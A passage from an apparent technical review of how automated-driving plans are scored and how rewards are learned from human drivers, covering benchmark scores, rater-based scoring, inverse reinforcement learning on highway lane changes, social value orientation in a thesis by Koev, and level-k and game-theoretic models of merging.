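The new score adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and smaller terms for staying in lane and for a second measure of comfort. It also doesn't penalise a violation, such as briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, if the human driver committed it in the same scene. Cao and colleagues recognise that this could hide real failures, because human driving isn't always safe.

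Progress and time to collision still have equal weights of 5, out of a total that is now 16. In the ramp illustration, with full marks on the other terms, waiting scores 0.81, while closing the gap and standing still both score 0.69. The new score therefore ranks the three plans as the old one did.

The reacting vehicles correct only part of the problem with replay. A driver behind now brakes when the car cuts in, so the simulation no longer produces a false collision. But the score does not penalize the car for causing that braking, and a forced merge can still get full marks. A negotiated merge remains difficult because the reacting vehicles do not open gaps for a car waiting alongside. Cao and colleagues list the simple behaviour of the background traffic as a limitation and suggest replacing it with learned traffic models. They do not claim that the new score predicts performance on real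 roads.

The new benchmark seems to reward caution more. In its March 2026 rankings, the best planner that relied on the car's sensors scored 54.5 overall and 75.4 for progress in the first stage. Another scored only 25.1 overall but 84.1 for progress in that stage.

### Scoring plans by human ratings

Having people judge the plans could catch some of what a formula misses. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *WOD-E2E* at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Their dataset has 4,021 recorded 20-second segments, chosen for rare events such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. They argue that the PDM Score suits such events badly. For example, it gives 0 to a car that leaves the drivable area to avoid an accident, and it requires the position of every obstacle, which is hard to define for a flock of birds.

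Trained raters first found the moment when the car had to make a decision. A model generated up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software reduced these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters picked three, at least one of which they considered appropriate. Each path started with 10 points. It lost 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults.

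The *rater feedback score* compares a planner's path with these three. Around each rated path is a zone within which a plan receives the full rating *s*. Outside the zone, the score falls quickly:

$$\text{score}=s\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

Here *d* is the plan's lengthwise or sideways distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed in that direction, whichever ratio is larger. Three seconds into a path that starts at 11 m/s or more, a plan may be up to 4 metres ahead or behind and up to 1 metre to the side. If it is 4.8 metres ahead of a path rated 10, *d* is 1.2 and the score is about 6.3. The planner gets the best result from the three paths, averaged over the positions at three and five seconds, and any final score below 4 becomes 4.

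This minimum could cause trouble in training. A plan that matches a path rated 1 gets 4 points, and so does a harmless plan that resembles none of the three paths. The score would give an agent no reason to prefer the harmless one.

Ratings add information that distance from the recorded path lacks. Across 19 entries to a public competition, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures. One entry was among the closest to the recorded paths but had one of the lower rater scores, while another was farther from them than many others but had one of the highest.

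Researchers have also used the rater score as a training reward. Poutine, a planner trained on it, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which was trained to stay close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues credit the choice of reward for much of the difference. But the two planners also learned from different data, and a third planner scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning. Training on a score can also be expected to improve that score.

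The ratings capture interaction only partly. A rater can recognise a near miss or needless hesitation, and may guess that another driver would have yielded. However, the display shows each proposed path alongside the recorded movements of the other road users, who were responding to what the Waymo car actually did. None of the five criteria covers whether the car made somebody else brake. The data also contain few merges, as manoeuvres on ramps make up only 1.7% of the driving.

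Other traffic doesn't react to planners tested on the dataset either, because Xu and colleagues found it too expensive to simulate the sensors realistically. On the ramp, a rater might deduct 1 point for inefficiency from the waiting plan and 2 points for a near miss from the plan that closes the gap. The waiting plan would then win by 9 to 8, the same order as under the PDM Score. But a rater who had watched the car wait for most of the 20 seconds could use the discretionary deductions to reverse that order.

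## A reward learned from human lane changes on the highway

Researchers can infer a reward from how people drive instead of asking them to rate plans. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) fitted a separate reward to each of several thousand recorded lane changes, then put agents that pursued these rewards back into the same traffic. More than 41% of the agents crashed or left the road, though none of the recorded drivers had.

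The reward came from a controller that used it to predict what human drivers would do, so errors in it could make a car's predictions about nearby drivers wrong. These errors would matter even more in a car that used the reward to choose its own actions, as the agents in this test did.

### A car that plans around the driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, introduced the controller. It plans like the courteous car described earlier, with rewards in place of costs, and assumes that the human will choose the best response to the car's plan. Let x be the current state, u a plan over a short horizon and R the return from it, with subscripts for the human (H) and the robot car (R):

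$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x,u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(x,u_R,u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

To improve a plan, the car has to work out how a small change in it would alter the car's return. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, splits this into a direct effect and an effect through the human:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

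The human's response has no formula of its own, because it is the result of an optimisation. But at the human's best plan the slope of the human's return is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

Everything on the right comes from the human's reward. If the reward's weights are wrong, the car mispredicts both the human's response and how its own movements would change that response.

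Sadigh and colleagues learned the reward weights from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on fixed routes. With the resulting driver model, the car merged ahead of a human, predicting that the human would brake. When it treated the human as a moving obstacle instead, it merged behind. The car also influenced drivers in ways nobody had programmed. It cut in front of the human when the researchers added a reward for slowing the human down. It blocked two lanes to make a driver change lanes, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first.

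Ten people then drove against the car in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. They slowed down, moved to the intended side and went first significantly more often when that response was the car's objective, although they did not respond exactly as the model predicted. This is good evidence that the car can influence people, but weak evidence that the learned reward is right, because almost any sensible reward would lead a driver to brake when a car cuts in. Siebinga and colleagues add that such simulators lack the danger and sensation of movement that affect drivers on real roads.

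### Four features and their weights

For their test, Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model from a later version of this research, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, because it came with enough mathematical detail and open code to copy. The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of four features:

$$R=\theta_{\text{speed}}\,\phi_{\text{speed}}+\theta_{\text{lane}}\,\phi_{\text{lane}}+\theta_{\text{road}}\,\phi_{\text{road}}+\theta_{\text{coll}}\,\phi_{\text{coll}}$$

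| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Preferred speed | The squared difference between the car's speed and the driver's preferred speed |
| Lane keeping | Closeness to the centre of a lane |
| Staying on the road | Closeness to the edge of the road |
| Collision avoidance | Closeness to another vehicle |

The researchers could not ask the drivers what speed they preferred, so they used the highest speed recorded for each car. The collision feature has the shape of a stretched hill centred on the other vehicle. Up to a constant factor, it is

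$$\phi_{\text{coll}}\propto\exp\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{\Delta x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{\Delta y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]$$

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the two vehicles' centres along and across the road. The researchers chose the size of the hill by trying several combinations on the first 15 demonstrations. The best width, σ with subscript y, was 1.4 metres, and lengths of 15 and 20 metres did equally well.

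When the feature's length parameter is 15 metres, a car 15 metres behind another scores 61% of what it would score if the two overlapped completely. The feature does not include speed, so the score is the same whether the car is matching the other car's speed or about to run into it.

The features are the same for every driver, and only the weights θ vary. Fitting means finding the weights that make a recorded drive most probable under the exponential choice model described earlier. The sum over all possible drives in that model is impractical to calculate for continuous motion. The researchers therefore used the method of Levine and Koltun, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, which approximates the return only near the recorded drive:

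$$\log P\approx\tfrac12\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|+\text{constant}$$

Here g is the slope of the return with respect to the driver's actions, and H is the curvature of the return. The first term is zero if no small change in the driving would have raised the return, and normally negative otherwise. The second is larger if the return falls steeply on either side of the driver's actions. The driver's actions therefore only need to have a higher return than nearby alternatives. Siebinga and colleagues split each drive into segments of five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, and added up the results.

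### Lane changes on German highways

The demonstrations came from highD, a public dataset of traffic that researchers recorded with drones above German highways. The drivers did not know they were being recorded, so they had no reason to change their behaviour. On average, a recording covers 416 metres of road and shows each vehicle for about 14 seconds.

The team used only lane changes to the left. German law requires drivers to return to the right lane when it is free, and the reward has no term for that rule, so it could not explain changes to the right. The team also left out the three recordings with a merging lane. The other 57 contained 5,581 single lane changes to the left.

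The fit failed for 2,302 of these, or 41%. In 97% of the failures, the procedure tended strongly towards a positive weight on the speed feature, which would mean the driver liked to be far from the preferred speed. With a positive weight, the return keeps rising as the speed moves further from the preferred speed, so it has no peak near the recorded drive and the approximation fails. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that a feature based on a car's highest speed may not suit real traffic, but that forcing the weight to be negative might have prevented the failures.

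A separate agent drove with each of the remaining 3,279 rewards, starting where the human had started. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, which the agent had access to in advance. The researchers call this a best case because each agent faced the same situation its reward was learned from.

They judged the agents in two stages. *Tactical* behaviour is the choice of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead, and *operational* behaviour is how a driver carries it out. A single measure of distance from the human's path can fail to separate the two. For example, an agent that hits a car in the next lane may still be close to where the human drove.

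| Agent's behaviour | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Followed the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The first row contains only successful lane changes, because cases where the agent changed lanes and then hit something count as collisions. That row is about 24% of all 5,581 demonstrations, including those where the fit failed.

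The agents that did change lanes left a smaller safety margin than people do. The researchers measured this with *inverse time to collision*, the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. A higher value means less time to react. At the moment of the lane change, the mean was 0.47 per second for the agents and 0.19 for the humans. With a 30-metre gap, these values mean closing speeds of about 14 and 6 metres per second. The agents also left a shorter average time gap, 0.85 seconds against 1.05.

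Both differences were statistically clear but small compared with the variation between drives, so many agents changed lanes with ordinary margins. The agents that stayed in their lane did worse. Most of them closed in on the car ahead and tailgated, whereas human followers drift back and forth around a gap they find comfortable.

### How the lane change distorts the collision weight

To find out why the agents drove badly, Siebinga and colleagues watched a random selection of them and identified two causes. The first is that drivers sometimes act for reasons the reward cannot represent. A driver may move into a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a truck farther ahead in the right lane, but the benefit comes only when the driver passes the truck. The agent plans only 0.2 seconds ahead, and in that time the move mainly brings the car closer to other vehicles, which the collision feature discourages.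 The researchers conclude that no choice of weights would make this reward produce the lane change.

The second cause lies in what the fit does with a driver who enters a lane close to other vehicles:

1. The driver leaves the right lane for a position where the collision feature is high.
2. The shape of the feature is fixed, so the fit can explain the move only by giving the feature a low weight.
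3. The agent takes over this weight. Changing lanes would still lower its reward slightly, so it stays in the right lane.
4. It catches up with a slower vehicle, and the low weight is too weak to make it brake.

Many of the agents that collided had learned from a demonstration in which the driver changed lanes and avoided a slower vehicle. The reward inferred from that lane change led the agent to hit the slower vehicle.

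An example with invented numbers shows how steps 2 and 3 fit together. Suppose closeness to other cars is 0.2 in the right lane and 0.6 in the left. Later, a car still in the right lane must either brake behind the truck, losing 1.5 points for reduced speed, or hit it, adding 1 to closeness.

| Reward | Modelled chance of changing lanes | Agent's choice of lane | Agent's choice behind the truck |
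|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 10 points per unit of closeness | 2% | Stay | Brake |
| Lose 1 point per unit of closeness | 40% | Stay | Hit the truck |
| Lose 10 points per unit of closeness, gain 5 for passing the truck | 73% | Change | Does not arise |

Lowering the penalty from 10 to 1 makes the recorded lane change much more probable, so the fit improves. But the lane change still scores lower than staying. The fitting model allows for people who don't always pick the best option, while the agent always picks it, so the agent never changes lanes. Adding the missing reason in the last row explains the driver better and lets the collision penalty stay high. (To use that reason, the agent would also have to plan far enough ahead to reach the truck.)

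Siebinga and colleagues mention adding some randomness to the agent's choices as a possible extension. In the example, an agent that chose with the model's own probabilities would change lanes 40% of the time. But if it stayed in its lane, it would hit the truck about 62% of the time, because the penalty would still be wrong.

### Why more demonstrations do not supply a missing feature

Each reward in the test came from a single lane change, and a natural response is to collect more data. The mathematics of fitting a weighted sum shows the limit of this. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the slope of the log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ for such a reward. Before any correction for overfitting, it is

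$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\sum_{\text{drives}}\big(f_{\text{human}}-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]\big)$$

where f is the list of feature totals over a drive and the second term is the average the model expects in the same situation. The best weights make this slope zero, which happens when the model matches the humans' totals for every listed feature.

The recorded drives affect the weights only through those totals. Suppose two groups of drivers face the same situations and have the same totals for speed, lane position and closeness, but one group makes the cars behind brake hard and the other does not. The fit gives both groups the same weights, even with a million drives from each.

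More data can even strengthen the distortion. In the truck example, suppose three out of four drivers change lanes. If the reward depends only on closeness, the best fit to this one decision is a bonus of about 2.7 points per unit of closeness. An agent with that reward would change lanes here, as most of the drivers did, but it would also seek out other cars.

Real recordings also contain many drivers who keep their distance, so adding ordinary car following to the lane changes would probably raise the collision weight and prevent some of the crashes. It would also make the unexplained lane changes look even less probable. Siebinga and colleagues accept that using single demonstrations may account for part of the mismatch, but they expect more data to help only slightly because they think the features are at fault. They did not test this by fitting one reward to many drives.

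### The features, the fit and the planning horizon

Siebinga and colleagues think the underlying problem is the assumed reward function, and that fitting it to human behaviour makes the problem worse. They would expect an agent with the same features and sensible hand-chosen weights to change lanes at the wrong moment. Fitting the weights to human behaviour led to collisions instead. A designer therefore cannot assume that weights learned from people are at least as safe as weights chosen by hand.

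The test does not fully separate the features from other possible causes, the most important of which is the planning horizon. The researchers kept the five planning steps of the earlier study, but each step lasted only one video frame, so the agent planned just 0.2 seconds ahead. At the data's average speed of 29.7 metres per second, a car covers about 6 metres in that time. An agent planning over so short a distance could have missed the benefit of overtaking a truck even if it had the right features. The researchers left longer horizons for later work.

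The simulation may also have inflated the number of failures. The agents could accelerate at up to 20 m/s², the highest value in the data, which would take a car from rest to 100 km/h in 1.4 seconds. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so a car behind could run into an agent that had stayed in a lane the human had left. Any overlap between vehicles counted as a collision.

These doubts apply more to the exact percentages than to the distorted weight, which results from how the model is fitted. Siebinga and colleagues did not test how much the errors would matter in a car that used the model for prediction. A car that wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in lane might speed up just as the other car moves over. If the model makes people look more aggressive than they are, the car may become too cautious. A controller with wide safety margins could tolerate some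 of both errors.

### Richer features and learned networks

If the features are the problem, better ones should help. Siebinga and colleagues recommend basing them on research into how people perceive risk, for example by replacing distance with time to collision. They argue that changing the size or shape of a distance-based feature would not be enough.

Other studies of highway driving support the general idea. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) learned two rewards from human lane changes, one with an extra feature for how unpredictable the surrounding cars were. That reward fitted new human data better. Similarly, adding the courtesy term described earlier to a learned reward brought the predicted paths significantly closer to those of real drivers.

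Huang and colleagues changed more of the method. They kept a weighted sum of features, but compared whole candidate manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or staying put, instead of actions over a fraction of a second. They also predicted how surrounding vehicles would respond, and included in the reward the braking that a manoeuvre might cause them. Both additions were important for matching human driving on recorded American highways. This is encouraging for merges, because most of the hand-written rewards omit braking by other drivers, but the learned reward included it only because the researchers had thought to add it.

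A neural network can build its own features from raw traffic information instead of relying on a list. Huang and colleagues considered this but kept the weighted sum because networks, though more expressive, may be harder to interpret and may work less well in new situations. A network also wouldn't account for the lane change any better than the four features did if the truck is outside its input or if passing the truck lies beyond its planning horizon.

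Agreement with human paths is also a limited test of any of these rewards. In a lane 4 metres wide, an average sideways error of 1 metre could come from an agent that always drives slightly off-centre, or from one that usually copies the human perfectly but occasionally swerves into the next lane. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend checking the agent's choice of manoeuvre first. They cite Srinivasan and colleagues, who also found it necessary to examine individual trajectories when the driver model is a neural network.

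## Rewards learned from drivers who differ and who react to each other

Most researchers pool many drivers' recordings and fit one reward to all of them, which assumes that all drivers want the same thing. Siebinga and colleagues avoided this assumption by fitting a separate reward to every lane change. Most researchers also tend to explain each driver's choices as if the other cars' movements were already fixed. In dense traffic, however, timid and pushy drivers share a lane and adjust to each other.

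### Why demonstrations fit many rewards

Suppose a driver at a merge can yield or go, and always yields. If drivers always choose the better option, any reward that gives yielding at least as many points as going explains this. Yielding could be worth 1 point more or 1,000 points more. In the master's thesis *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Delft University of Technology), Koev (2026) notes that even a reward of zero for everything fits.

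The exponential choice model narrows the range, but not to a single reward, because researchers must also assume how consistently drivers pick the better option. The model represents this consistency with a factor β that multiplies the returns. For a driver who yields nine times out of ten, β times the difference in return must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference could be 2.2 points for a driver with β = 1, or 22 points for a more erratic driver with β = 0.1. Researchers often just set β to 1, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) do in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*.

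The reason a driver yields is also unclear, since it may be courtesy or fear of a crash. Courteous and fearful drivers behave alike until they meet a car that is already slowing down. The fearful driver then goes, while the courteous one may still wait.

Pooling drivers adds another ambiguity. Suppose 100 drivers each make this choice once, and 50 yield. They could all be indifferent, or half could strongly prefer to yield and half strongly prefer not to. Watching the same drivers make the choice repeatedly would distinguish these cases, but the German highway recordings, for example, show each vehicle only briefly.

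A single reward fitted to these drivers scores the two actions equally. If one more driver had yielded, yielding would have scored about 0.04 points higher, and an agent that always takes the higher-scoring action would yield every time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore differences between drivers and that their learned reward is "essentially an averaged result". Researchers can instead sort the drivers into groups and learn a reward for each, but, as Koev points out, a designer still has to decide which of the rewards the car should use.

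### Three kinds of synthetic driver

Koev tested what happens when the demonstrators disagree. The demonstrators were simulated, so Koev knew exactly what reward each of them was pursuing. They differed in *social value orientation*, a measure from social psychology that expresses how much people weigh their own outcomes against other people's as an angle α. Koev's version is

$$R_\alpha=\cos\alpha\;r_{\text{own}}+\sin\alpha\;r_{\text{social}}$$

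An egoistic driver (0°) counts only its own reward, an altruistic driver (90°) counts only the social reward, and a prosocial driver (45°) weighs them equally. The car's own reward covers progress, speed, delay, arrival and collisions. The social reward gives points for slowing or stopping near a junction while other cars approach, and deducts points for making them brake, a penalty that most of the rewards in earlier sections lacked.

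The social part of the measure is usually how well the other drivers do. Koev found that this could not separate prosocial from altruistic drivers, whose neighbours earned 12.16 and 12.24 points per drive. Counting only the car's own effect on its neighbours gave averages of −2.00 for egoistic drivers, 0.68 for prosocial drivers and 1.76 for altruistic drivers. These averages put the groups in the right order, but scores varied so much between drives that the gap between prosocial and altruistic drivers is still negligible by the statistical scale Koev uses.

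### What the learner made of mixed demonstrations

Koev mixed equal amounts of driving from the three groups and applied IQ-Learn, an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s, and calculates the reward from it:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$$

V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The reward for a step is therefore the expected return minus the discounted value of the next state.

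In a small *gridworld*, where two cars move one square at a time towards a crossing, the learned agent waited four steps and then crossed. In a larger gridworld with random cross-traffic and three speeds, it stopped before the junction and never crossed, even with no traffic in sight. At a more realistic simulated intersection, it hesitated, spending about half its time stationary, and reached its destination in 24% of drives.

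Koev describes this as the reward collapsing onto an arbitrary kind of driving. But two of the three groups in the data often yield, so a cautious result may reflect the majority. Koev also writes in the thesis introduction that the reward can oscillate between kinds of driving, but reports no case of this in the experiments.

The introduction also claims that a minority of aggressive drivers would make the learned agent crash more. This is plausible, because a fit to average behaviour will treat some of the minority's near misses as acceptable to everyone. However, Koev ran out of time for the planned experiments, so the claim remains untested.

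### Steering the reward towards a chosen angle

To get a particular kind of driving from the mixed data, Koev added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L=L_{\text{IQ}}+\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\lambda R_{\alpha})^2\big]$$

The first term fits the demonstrations. The second is the squared difference between the learned reward r and a target built from the reward for the designer's chosen angle, so among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, it favours the one closest to the target. In practice, Koev calculated the target from the rewards accumulated over the rest of the drive, to match the scale of Q. The weight λ has to be large enough. In the larger gridworld, with an egoistic target, values up to 0.5 changed nothing, and values of 1 or more reliably made the agent cross.

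In the small gridworld, the agent with the egoistic target drove straight through and made the other car wait. With the prosocial target, it waited one step, let the other car pass and then crossed. With the altruistic target, it waited four steps, as it had without any target.

At the simulated intersection, the agent chose among three speeds, and other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The experts in the table are the simulated demonstrators.

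| Agent | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic expert | 29% | 70% | 1% | 2% |
| Learned, egoistic target | 29% | 55% | 16% | 21% |
| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% | 33% |
| Learned, prosocial target | 23% | 46% | 32% | 33% |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% | 62% |
| Learned, altruistic target | 11% | 1% | 88% | 71% |
| Learned, no target | 18% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

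The target evidently changes how the agent drives, but does not make the agent a good driver. Moving from the egoistic to the prosocial target lowered the collision rate from 29% to 23%, but arrivals fell almost in proportion, so collisions per 100 arrivals only fell from 53 to 50. The prosocial agent also collided more often than the agent with no target, although it arrived about twice as often.

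The prosocial agent had a collision rate of 23%, compared with 25% for its expert, and Koev takes this as evidence that the agent learned driving skill from all three groups. But the difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and the agent completed fewer crossings than the expert.

The altruistic agent waits because its reward favours waiting. A stopped car near the junction gains 0.2 points at every step for each car within 20 metres and loses 0.15 of its own reward for the delay. At 90° the delay has no weight, and even at 45° waiting brings a small net gain as long as one other car is near. The earlier ramp example had a similar problem when the penalty for braking was too large.

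A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the demonstrations contribute. Koev trained each expert directly on R with the corresponding angle, and the method then uses the same formula as its target. A designer who has that formula and a simulator could train on it directly and get the prosocial expert, which arrived more often than the learned agent and had a similar collision rate. Human demonstrations might add skills or customs that the formula leaves out, but these synthetic ones cannot show whether they would. Koev calls the reliance on synthetic experts the biggest limitation, and acknowledges that writing the two parts of the reward by hand brings back some of the work that learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid.

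### How deeply drivers reason about each other

Koev's simulated drivers differed in what they wanted. Real drivers also differ in what they expect others to do, and this affects the reward that researchers infer from their driving. A driver who speeds up as another car tries to merge may care little about safety, or may be confident that the other car will back off.

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, tried to infer drivers' rewards and expectations together. They assigned each driver a level of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object and picks the action with the best immediate reward. A level-1 driver assumes the other driver is at level 0, a level-2 driver assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. The levels measure how deeply drivers reason about each other's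 thinking, not how many seconds ahead they plan.

At each level k above 0, the driver follows the exponential choice model:

$$\pi^k(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^k(s,a)}$$

Here Qᵏ is the return the driver expects from an action if the other driver reasons at level k − 1. Nobody can observe the levels, so the method starts with all of them equally likely and updates the probabilities after each action. For example, if a level-1 driver would speed up 20% of the time and a level-2 driver 60% of the time, and these are the only two levels, seeing a driver speed up raises the probability of level 2 from 50% to 75%. If the driver speeds up again, it rises to 90%. The method then adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded driving more probable, given the estimated levels, and repeats both steps.

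The researchers used forced merges from INTERACTION, a public collection of recorded traffic from several countries. In each merge, one car had to enter a lane that another car occupied. The researchers learned rewards from 30 merges and tested them on another 15. The rewards combined progress, comfort and safety.

Tian and colleagues compared their method with two others. One treated every driver as level 1. The other was a leader-follower model, which treats each driver's actions as the best response to the other driver's recorded path, as though the driver had known that path in advance. They say the earlier research on the courteous car and on planning around a driver's response also learned rewards this way.

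In one test merge, both drivers accelerated at first. The merging driver then eased off slightly, saw the driver in the main lane slow down, and accelerated into the gap. The new method reproduced this. With every driver at level 1, both cars tried to yield until the approaching end of the lane forced the merging car to go. Under the leader-follower model, each car adjusted to the path the other had taken in the recording, and the merging car yielded when it should have gone first. The researchers picked this merge because it was complex, but the averages over the test set also favor the new method.

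| Method | Average distance from the real paths (no unit given) | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader-follower | 24.02 | 60% |

The percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 merges out of 15, so the sample is small. Still, the leader-follower model did little better than chance at predicting who would yield, which is a serious failure for a model of merging.

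The weights learned under the leader-follower model were also unstable. Tian and colleagues fitted each model 15 times from random starting weights. Under the leader-follower model, the weights for the driver in the main lane settled on two different sets of values, one emphasising safety and the other progress. This is the same non-uniqueness as in the two-action example, but in real data.

Their own method assumes that a driver's level of reasoning stays constant throughout a merge, although they noticed that drivers seemed to compete for dominance at the start. It also learns one reward for all merging drivers and another for all drivers in the main lane, so if some drivers are simply more aggressive, the method can only attribute this to a different level of reasoning or to noise.

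### Inferring everybody's reward as a game

An alternative is to treat the merge as a game and look for the rewards that make all the drivers' behaviour fit together. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, assume that drivers reach a noisy equilibrium. Each driver usually picks actions with a low expected cost, given how the others tend to behave, and the others do the same:

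$$\pi^i(a\mid s)\propto e^{-\bar Q^i(s,a)}$$

Here Q̄ is driver i's expected remaining cost after action a, averaged over the other drivers' possible actions. Those actions depend in turn on driver i's policy, so all the policies must be solved together.

For example, in a small game, two similar drivers reach a merge at the same moment, and each decides whether to go or yield without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented costs for one of them.

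| | The other goes | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 4 | 0 |
| Yield | 1 | 2 |

If the other driver goes with probability p, a driver who goes loses 4p points on average, and one who yields loses 2 − p. When both drivers behave alike, the equilibrium is p ≈ 0.44. Both go in about 20% of merges, although each then loses 4 points.

A researcher might explain each choice as if the driver had known what the other would do. When the other driver went, 44% of drivers went too. To explain this, the researcher has to set the penalty for both going at only about 1.2, which makes the drivers seem to care much less about a conflict than they do. The researcher has mistaken their uncertainty about the other driver for recklessness.

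The method of Mehr and colleagues starts with a guess at each driver's weights and simulates the equilibrium. It then adjusts one driver's weights to bring the simulated driving closer to the recordings, solves the game again and moves on to the next driver. They applied it to 87 merges at one Chinese on-ramp, also from INTERACTION. Each merge involved a merging car, the car behind it and the car ahead, which they treated as a moving obstacle. For comparison, they inferred each driver's costs separately and fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to the same data.

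Joint inference predicted the cars' positions over five seconds significantly better than separate inference, and about as well as the Intelligent Driver Model. Results for speeds and distances were mixed.

| Average | Recorded | Joint inference | Separate inference | Intelligent Driver Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Speed of car behind (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
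| Distance, merging car to car ahead (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Distance, merging car to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

Joint inference was the most accurate on both speeds but the least accurate on both distances. It overestimated the space between the merging car and the car behind, which the two drivers are negotiating over, by 1.3 metres. Mehr and colleagues think the distances are more uncertain. They describe no separate set of test merges, so the comparison mostly shows how well each model fits this one ramp.

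The method assumes that drivers are close to equilibrium, that the researchers know how the cars respond to the controls, and that costs are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. Tian and colleagues reject the equilibrium assumption because people rarely reason that far in practice, but neither study tested its method against the other's. A game can also have several equilibria. The costs in the example allow two more, in which one driver goes about 80% of the time and the other about 12%, and the costs alone do not determine which driver goes more often.

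### How people drive and how a car should drive

A reward inferred from recordings describes how people drive. An automated car needs that description to predict the drivers around it, including the rude ones. Researchers often use the same reward to decide how the car itself should drive, which is a separate question. Wu and colleagues, for example, propose learning what human drivers try to optimise and giving that reward to automated cars.

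In the merges that Tian and colleagues studied, the inferred reward for drivers in the main lane emphasised progress and comfort, while the reward for merging drivers gave more weight to safety. The researchers attribute this difference to drivers with the right of way leaving it to others to avoid a crash. The main-lane reward is useful for predicting what those drivers will do, but an automated car that adopted it would rely on other drivers to avoid crashes.

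There is still a good case for imitation. Wu and colleagues argue that people struggle to understand a car that doesn't behave as they expect and lose trust in it, and that excessive caution can be as unsafe as aggression. Custom also helps settle situations like the game above, which have several stable outcomes and are dangerous when two drivers expect different ones.

These expectations vary from place to place. In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues (2025) put pairs of drivers in a shared virtual-reality simulator in New York and Israel. In the scenario they analysed, the two drivers approached an unsigned intersection from opposite directions and both had to turn left. As they approached, the New York drivers tended to speed up into the space ahead, while the Israeli drivers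 tended to slow down. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers suggest that Israeli drivers would find a car that accelerates towards an intersection harder to interpret. The result comes from a few dozen usable drives of one simulated manoeuvre, so it is better evidence that driving customs differ than that either place follows a particular rule.

Drivers in the same place also differ, however, so a designer who uses imitation still has to decide whether the car should copy the average driver, the most common kind or the most careful. If nobody decides, the mix of drivers in the recordings determines the result.

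Koev argues for making the choice openly. If a manufacturer declares the angle it has chosen, regulators can set a minimum and insurers can adjust premiums. Without such rules, a delivery company could choose an egoistic setting to save time, and other road users would bear the extra risk. Koev leaves open who should decide, since passengers, regulators and fleet operators want different things. The social reward in the thesis omits pedestrians and cyclists, and its fixed angle cannot adapt to local customs.

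The angle's meaning also depends on how many points the designer gives for yielding, braking and arriving, so two cars with a declared angle of 45° could behave very differently. Koev suggests checking a trained car by calculating an angle from the rewards it earns. But this measured angle depends on how much of each kind of reward the car can earn, as well as on the weights set by the declared angle. The prosocial expert, which Koev trained at 45°, earned 4.88 points for itself and 0.68 for its effect on others, which gives a measured angle of about 8°. An auditor who expected the two angles to match would wrongly reject this expert.

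A designer can combine the two approaches by predicting other drivers with a reward learned from local recordings and giving the car a different reward for its own driving. The courteous car was similar in that it used a model of the human driver's costs, but its designers chose how much weight to give them. A chosen norm must still work among drivers who do not follow it. Koev warns that pushy drivers could exploit cars that always yield. A car that refuses to force its way in may also wait a long time on a ramp where everybody else does.

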